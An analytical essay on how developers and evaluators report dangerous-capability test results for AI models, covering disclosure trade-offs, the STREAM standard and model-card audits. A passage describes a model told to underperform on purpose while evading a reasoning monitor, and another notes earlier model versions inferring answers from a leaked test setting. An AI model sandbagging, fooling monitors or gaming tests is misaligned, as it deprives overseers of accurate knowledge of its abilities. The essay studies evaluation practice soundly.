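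Most of MLCommons's reasoning also applies to capability tests. Their results can't be withdrawn once published either, the worst realistic harm is at least as bad, and a sensitive figure about a named model still needs a margin of error. Pooling results across models works poorly for capability tests, because a developer or government can't use an average over eight models to decide whether a particular one needs stronger protection. It works better for safeguards tests, where readers can learn that current safeguards are weak without learning whose are weakest.

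Misuse requires a model that is both capable and willing to help, so results on capability and willingness are more dangerous together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of MLCommons's eight systems, and Jin and colleagues have already published its scores on biology and chemistry questions in FUSE. A separate weapons result from MLCommons would add how willing the model is to help. Before releasing a figure, a tester should therefore check what other groups have published about the same model.

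BioTIER does nearly the opposite, naming the models but hiding a sensitive subject. An attacker can learn from it which models refuse least, but not on what subject. The MLCommons results reveal the hazard without identifying the system. BioTIER's approach is more useful to the public because it lets people compare developers, but it also depends more on keeping the subject secret.

### Can a result itself do harm?

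Shevlane and colleagues think that a bare result can be harmful. It could demonstrate a new offensive technology and encourage investment in weapons programmes, cyberattacks or digital repression. It could also tip off competitors about a coming product or show them that they are falling behind, which might lead them to rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. As one possible policy, they suggest that developers tell each other only when a model passes a high threshold of dangerous capability, and wait until deployment to share more.

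A threshold report gives only a yes or no, so competitors can't tell from it how far a model has passed the threshold. It protects much less against the other danger, which is that news of a model's new capability might lead someone to start a weapons programme. If the threshold is high, a yes means that the capability is serious.

Later work on disclosure raises similar concerns. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that leaked evaluation results could point rivals or malicious actors towards research they wouldn't have thought promising. She recommends that government AI safety institutes not share results by default before a model is deployed, and that they decide case by case afterwards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that news of a large shift in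 computing power towards a company's internal use could push competitors to speed up, and proposes disclosing normalised figures or high-level summaries instead.

The main argument for publishing more is that it would mainly inform officials, legislators and the public, who can't demand precautions against abilities they don't know about. Developers already have a good idea of what their models can do, though any who underestimate their models may guard them too lightly. A striking result may attract investment, but some of that money would have arrived later anyway, so the lasting effect on the speed of progress is smaller than it first appears.

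This addresses the concern about competitors fairly well but the concern about attackers less well, because most would-be attackers are also outsiders and may learn as much from a result as a legislator does.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that AI's real-world effect on weapons development remained unclear, partly because key safety assessments and evidence about attackers were confidential. Evaluators have since published some results. The 2026 edition repeats the finding that a recent model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 exceeded every human expert's score on its tests of biological knowledge.

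Shevlane and colleagues argue by analogy with the nuclear bomb rather than from a case in which a published score led to an attack. The analogy fits some results much better than others. In the 1940s, one fact could be enough to decide whether an enormous project was worth starting, whereas another high score on a virology test adds very little to several earlier ones. The Screening Evasion score in ABC-Bench is closer to the bomb case, because it shows that AI agents can often do a dangerous task for which no published protocol exists. Liu and colleagues published it anyway, and it gave companies that screen DNA orders a reason to strengthen their checks.

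The best precaution depends on the harm a tester expects. If the figure would show attackers which model to use, she can pool the models' results or replace their names with codes. If it would set off a race between developers, she can delay publication until the model is on the market. None of these precautions helps when the result reveals that something is possible at all. For entirely new biological threats, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes alerting the model's developer when a secure test finds one. Ideally, companies would then share ways to reduce the danger without disclosing the threat.

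Several recent proposals would give different readers different amounts of detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the broad findings of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes reporting tiers for biological evaluations in its *Issue Brief*, and notes that fuller reports increase trust and help other researchers replicate the work. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists some risk evaluations among the things competing developers would gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

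Sharing results only between a developer and a regulator removes public pressure on both. The California report argues that public disclosure is much more likely to hold companies to account, because journalists, researchers and civil society, as well as governments, can act on it.

MLCommons's point that publication cannot be undone is a good reason to wait, but waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a developer releases a model's weights without seeing a withheld result that might have changed its decision, the release cannot be undone. A tester who withholds a result from the public can reduce this risk by giving it to the developer and the relevant government body immediately, and by setting a date to reconsider publication.

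## What developers publish in model reports, and what they could add

Most published scores on dangerous-capability tests come from the models' developers, who have a commercial interest in how the results look. They publish the scores in a model report, also called a system card or model card, usually on the day the model is released. The test items are often private, and the developer may have tested a version of the model that nobody else can use. Outsiders can therefore seldom repeat the tests, and can judge the results only from what the developer chooses to report.

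*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for model reports, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The group revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They warn against leaving disclosure to a company's discretion, citing the drug maker Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of Vioxx for five years. The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can meet every criterion if the report gives readers enough information to see that it is bad.

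### What STREAM requires

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a further requirement for full credit. The information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts and the developer leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. These are the criteria that bear most directly on summary statistics:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
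|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many items the model attempted | If the developer used part of a longer test, its full length and how the developer chose the part |
| Scoring | The form of the answers | Unusual scoring rules, and any departure from the test designer's method |
| Score | The mean, the maximum or another suitable statistic | The reason for choosing it |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
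| Other test conditions | Results with, for example, different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | A summary statistic for each condition, or the reason there are none |
| Human comparison | Who took the test, their scores, time limit and resources | Recruitment, incentives, margins of error and differences from the model's test |
| Example item | One item and a sample answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical in difficulty and relevance |

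A developer that has no human scores must explain why and offer another reference point, such as a panel's view of which scores would be worrying.

Only the example item reveals any of the test's text, and a developer could redact much of it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that hides the pathogen, the genetic changes and more than a thousand words of the sample answer. Readers can still see what kind of answer the question demands and that its difficulty is about average. This won't work for every item, since the structure of a question can sometimes reveal its subject. In that case, the developer would have to use a less sensitive item and say that it isn't typical.

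McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. The mean describes the model's usual performance, while the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer can do harm. But the maximum depends heavily on how many times the developer ran the test. In one of their examples, a model averages 47.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs. The best of ten such runs would typically be about 13 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 21 points. A maximum is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, which the standard requires only for full credit.

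The standard also does not specify which margin of error to publish. The example gives a 95 per cent interval of 42.1 to 52.5, which is almost exactly what ten runs with that standard deviation would produce, so it seems to cover only the variation between runs of the fixed test. With 48 right-or-wrong questions, the margin for similar questions in general could be as large as 14 points either way. A developer could get full credit for an interval that covers only the fixed test, though readers will take it to apply more widely.

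STREAM encourages, but doesn't require, a plot of the full distribution of scores, such as a histogram of success counts. None of its 28 criteria covers the number of items that a new model and its predecessor both solved.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports with the STREAM standard. The reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. The companies had published them before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows their ordinary reporting practice rather than their compliance with the standard.

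Sixteen of 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. (The total is 23 instead of 28 presumably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.) These figures take the best example of each practice from any of the three reports, and individual tests were reported much less completely. The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

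The three companies often left out different statistics. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have added the statistic it left out, as a competitor had already published it for a version of the same test.

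Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not how the model compared with a trained biologist. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's results, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is also imperfect, because the experts answered the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

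No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example item, a full account of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. The lack of examples matters most when a test is private. Anthropic, for instance, described 33 questions on knowledge of biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". That description doesn't show whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which would be very different findings. Contamination is a weak reason for withholding every item, since one published example would affect at most one of the 33 questions.

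The three auditors also co-wrote STREAM. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests independently and by sending their judgements to the companies for comment. Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.

### One virology test, two answer formats

The audit's best example of a misleading summary comes from OpenAI's o3 report. In it, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct option per question. SecureBio later recommended asking models to pick out every true statement from a list. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

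The most likely explanation is that the easier format had stopped separating strong models from weaker ones. Guessing and elimination help a lot when exactly one option is right, but much less when any combination of statements might be right. Even with four statements, a random guess is right only about one time in fifteen.

Chance may explain part of the contrast. On a test of about 320 questions, if the two models' successes were unrelated, equal scores of 59 per cent would be compatible with a true difference of nearly 8 points in either direction. On the same assumption, the 9-point gap in the harder format would have a margin of about the same size. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Even so, a headline of "no change" was much stronger than the evidence for it. A sentence on the answer format would have warned readers, and reporting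 how many questions both models got right would have shown how precise the comparison was.

### What the GPT-6 Astra report contains

OpenAI has since adopted SecureBio's format. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much more capable model, and the biology section includes several details that Reed and colleagues had found missing or inconsistent. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, which is the "High" level in the company's safety framework. For each test, the card gives the number of items, the answer format, a human reference point and two scores, one that counts refusals as wrong answers and one that counts them as right.

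| Test | Items | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Threshold | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | Experts' most common answer to each question |
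| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treats the model as High. It doesn't say how many results would have had to differ to change its conclusion, so it still doesn't meet STREAM's criterion on evidence against the conclusion. The thresholds are public, so readers can at least apply their own rule.

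The thresholds are less comparable than they look. Individual mistakes tend to cancel, so the experts' most common answer is usually better than a typical expert's. This makes 80 per cent a demanding standard. The 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of the best two or three, so a different 12 scientists could easily have produced a threshold several points higher or lower. Under STREAM, developers would publish margins of error for human scores as well as for model scores.

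The same report has further tests on cyberattacks. Sandbox Bench, an internal one, gives the model 22 challenges in which it must break into a piece of software and recover a hidden string of text. Putting it beside the 60-item biology test shows how unevenly one developer reports results within a single document:

| | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Sandbox Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 60 | 22 |
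| Scoring | Four options, one right answer | Recovery of a hidden string |
| Result | 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals as successes | 10 of 22 |
| Results by group | Not in the text | 4 of 5 runtimes, 5 of 14 file parsers, 1 of 3 network proxies |
| Previous model | "Similar to past models" | 1 of 22, a runtime |
| Human comparison | Experts' most common answers | Not in the text |
| Version without refusals | Not in the text | Not in the text |
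| Example item | General description | General description |

The cyber test is too small for a precise score, but its counts by group support a useful comparison. Astra solved four of the five runtime challenges, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. The overlap isn't given, but McNemar's exact test gives a significant difference whether or not Sol's one success is among Astra's four. OpenAI withholds the names of the software because most of the flaws were still unfixed. Once the makers have fixed them, OpenAI could publish the results for each challenge with much less risk.

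Some other figures show why a score needs a clear definition. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering with 262 challenges, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2 per cent at pass@4, which it describes as the maximum accuracy achieved by any of four trials. That could mean that Astra solved 260 challenges at least once in four attempts, which is the usual meaning of pass@4, or, more impressively, that its best single run solved 260. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in a browser's code engine, OpenAI changed its scoring rule slightly from its previous report, which raised scores a little. A reader who compared the two reports without noticing the change would mistake some of the increase for progress.

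A test of evading DNA screening shows why the maximum can matter more than the mean. SecureBio ran it on versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training. Astra's mean score was 0.728 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.726. But Astra also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit for both its strategy and its success, which a report of only the two means would have left out. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability, and its practical value remains uncertain.

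Other problems were visible only in the transcripts. In one protein-binding test, the model had to pick the one working protein out of five without knowing how many worked. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0.0 per cent on this test, which would not have led a reader to suspect a leak. OpenAI disclosed the fault when it retired the test. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different flaw from public records. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the score.

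### Results with and without safeguards

A developer usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and may add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. A test can therefore measure at least three versions: the "helpful-only" model, which has had no refusal training or has had it undone; the model that refuses; and the complete product with its classifiers. A single score can't describe all three, and whether Astra passes the experts' threshold on the 60-item biology test depends on which version is tested.

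OpenAI's two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 right answers out of 60. If each is the result of one run, the model answered 38 items correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. What it would have scored without refusing depends on those 16 items:

| Assumption about the 16 refused items | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows none of the answers | 38 | 63% |
| It would guess among the four options | 42 | 70% |
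| It would do as well as on the items it answered | About 52 | 86% |
| It knows all of the answers | 54 | 90% |

The threshold is 48 right answers, so the model passes if it can correctly answer at least 10 of the 16 items it refused. With only 60 items, the standard error is 4 to 6 points, while the refusals leave a range of 27 points. A confidence interval around either published score would therefore leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

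OpenAI uses the highest figure to avoid underestimating the model, which is sensible when deciding how much protection the model needs. But this rule works badly for tracking capability over time, because a model that refuses more items gets a higher adjusted score even if it is no more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the large changes in scores to safety training.

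SecureBio uses another rule, which leaves refused items out of the calculation. On the virology test, it reported 57.8 per cent for a pre-release version of Astra. Readers can apply the same rule to OpenAI's two scores, which imply that the model refused about 7 per cent of the questions and answered 60 per cent of the rest correctly. That is only about 2 points above SecureBio's figure, and the two groups may have tested different versions of the model under different conditions. Readers can make this comparison because OpenAI published both scores. SecureBio's rule can also mislead, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may also be the hardest. The score on the remaining items could therefore be higher or lower than the score on the full test.

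A helpful-only version avoids these assumptions by answering the questions. Its score is the best guide to what someone could do with the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing it. It also matters if the developer's own staff use a version with fewer restrictions. The score with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would get, and the difference between the two scores shows how much of the protection depends on the safeguards working.

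Neither the ordinary version of a model nor the helpful-only version is guaranteed to show the model at its best. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training needed to stop refusals had damaged its abilities. OpenAI found a similar gap when it tested how well Astra predicts the effects of mutations on the function of a human protein. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI put the higher score in its table. The higher score is the right one for judging danger, but readers should see both.

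A model could also score badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the multiple-choice questions from WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a second program that reads the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, the experiment is not evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests. But a low score with no sign of deception in the model's reasoning is now weaker evidence of low ability than it was a generation earlier.

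Some companies now release the same model with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For such a model, results with fewer safeguards describe a version that some customers can use, as well as what an attacker might obtain by breaking the safeguards.

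Reporting only that a model is below a threshold can leave out qualifications that would change what readers conclude. In the *Claude Fable 5* card (2026), Anthropic judged that its model did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

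Developers also make comparative claims that no single score can support. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier model. Readers would need paired results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, both tested without safeguards, to check this conclusion.

### A fuller report on 60 questions

OpenAI or any other developer could report the 60-item biology test in much more detail without printing a word of it. With invented numbers, an entry might contain the following figures:

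| Figure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version: right, wrong, refused | 38, 6, 16 |
| Helpful-only version: right, wrong | 47, 13 |
| Items both versions answered correctly | 36 |
| Refused items that the helpful-only version answered correctly | 10 |
| Previous model, helpful-only: right, wrong | 45, 15 |
| Items both helpful-only models answered correctly | 42 |
| Helpful-only version shown the answer options without the questions: right | 24 |

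The helpful-only version scores 78 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points, which is too imprecise to show whether it is better or worse than the experts' consensus of 80 per cent. The published figure of 90 per cent would have put it well ahead of the experts, and the published figure of 63 per cent well behind.

The comparison with the previous model is also inconclusive. The newer model solves five items that the older one failed and fails three that the older one solved, a net gain of 3.3 points. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on that gain is 11 points, too high to support a claim that the newer model is "no more capable".

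The last row shows that the wording of the options reveals a good deal about the right answers. The model gets 24 right without seeing the questions, while blind guessing would get about 15. The developer should then rewrite the options or warn readers that part of the score reflects test-taking skill.

These figures are based on one attempt per item. With several attempts, the developer could replace the right-and-wrong counts with a histogram of success counts for each version, and give the number of runs. It could also report how many items every recent model answers correctly. OpenAI suspects that models have reached the limit of what this test can measure. Readers could check this if they knew that, say, 40 of the 60 items no longer distinguish between recent models.

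The public report should leave out subtotals for the five stages in the creation of a biological threat, because attackers could use them to guess where the model is most helpful, even from only about 12 items. A developer that plans to release the model's weights should also think carefully before publishing how many refused items the helpful-only version can answer. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and they could use this figure to judge how much they would gain. The figure is less useful to an attacker if the model runs only on the developer's servers, and the public has a strong interest in knowing how much depends on the safeguards.

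The extra work would be modest for a developer that already has a helpful-only version. Running 60 multiple-choice questions a few more times costs almost nothing, and a program can count the overlaps. Tests with human graders would be more expensive to repeat, so a developer might reasonably report fewer figures for them and explain why.

### Details that only an independent body sees

Under STREAM, a developer may omit from its public model report any details that it reasonably believes should stay private, such as dangerous information or proprietary methods, and still get credit for them. To get credit, the developer must state in the report that it gave those particular details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and must include that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues call this a third-party attestation.

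Reed and colleagues recommend attestation especially for elicitation methods, such as prompts and tools, which a developer may want to keep from attackers and competitors. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it. An outside expert who had seen the prompts could tell readers which explanation is right.

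An attestation needs detail to be useful, since "We have reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone read a slide presentation. A useful statement would list what the independent body received, what it checked, what it did not check, and who paid for the work. For summary statistics, the most valuable check is also one of the easiest. The developer would give the body the item-level scores, and the body would recompute every published figure from them. It could then examine a random sample of items and transcripts to see whether the grading was sound. Recomputing the figures would take a competent analyst a few hours and would remove the need to trust the developer's arithmetic, but it wouldn't show that the developer had tested the model well or handed over every run.

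The GPT-6 Astra report includes a good example of how to state limits. The UK AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, and the report lists reservations alongside the findings. The institute had little time and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent. It thought contamination might have inflated one estimate, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. The institute was reporting its own test results, not attesting to details that OpenAI withheld, but an attestation written with the same care would be useful.

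OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report, which contains details that might help attackers. It also withholds three detailed scenarios it developed for biological and chemical threats, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, but it shared them with "select trusted third parties" for feedback and validation. This meets the first half of STREAM's rule in spirit, but to meet the second half, the company would have to name these parties and publish what they concluded.

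Outside evaluators can also publish their own reports. SecureBio says in its principles for model assessment that it has released reports on pre-release tests independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to continue when this is necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity. Independent publication protects readers against a developer that quotes only the favourable parts of an assessment. However, evaluators still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those developers.

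### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require developers to disclose some of their safety results, and both let them keep certain details from the public. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

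Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that sign send the EU's AI Office a full model report, which includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office may therefore see actual test questions and answers. Developers publish a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

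Officials also receive information about models that the public can't yet use. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the AI policy research institute IAPS, covers three regulatory frameworks that call for such reports, including the EU Code. Developers have to describe their safeguards for internal use and the risks that remain. The guide offers a format for a single report that would satisfy all three frameworks.

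Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which summary statistics developers should publish. A company could write that its model "remained below our threshold for concern" and arguably have summarised its result, but readers would not learn the score or whether the model had refused half the questions. STREAM's criteria would provide much of the missing information for chemical and biological tests, and regulators could recommend them without asking companies to publish dangerous details. The AI Office is also well placed to supply the missing attestations. If it obtained the item-level scores, it could publish a short statement that the developer's public figures match them.
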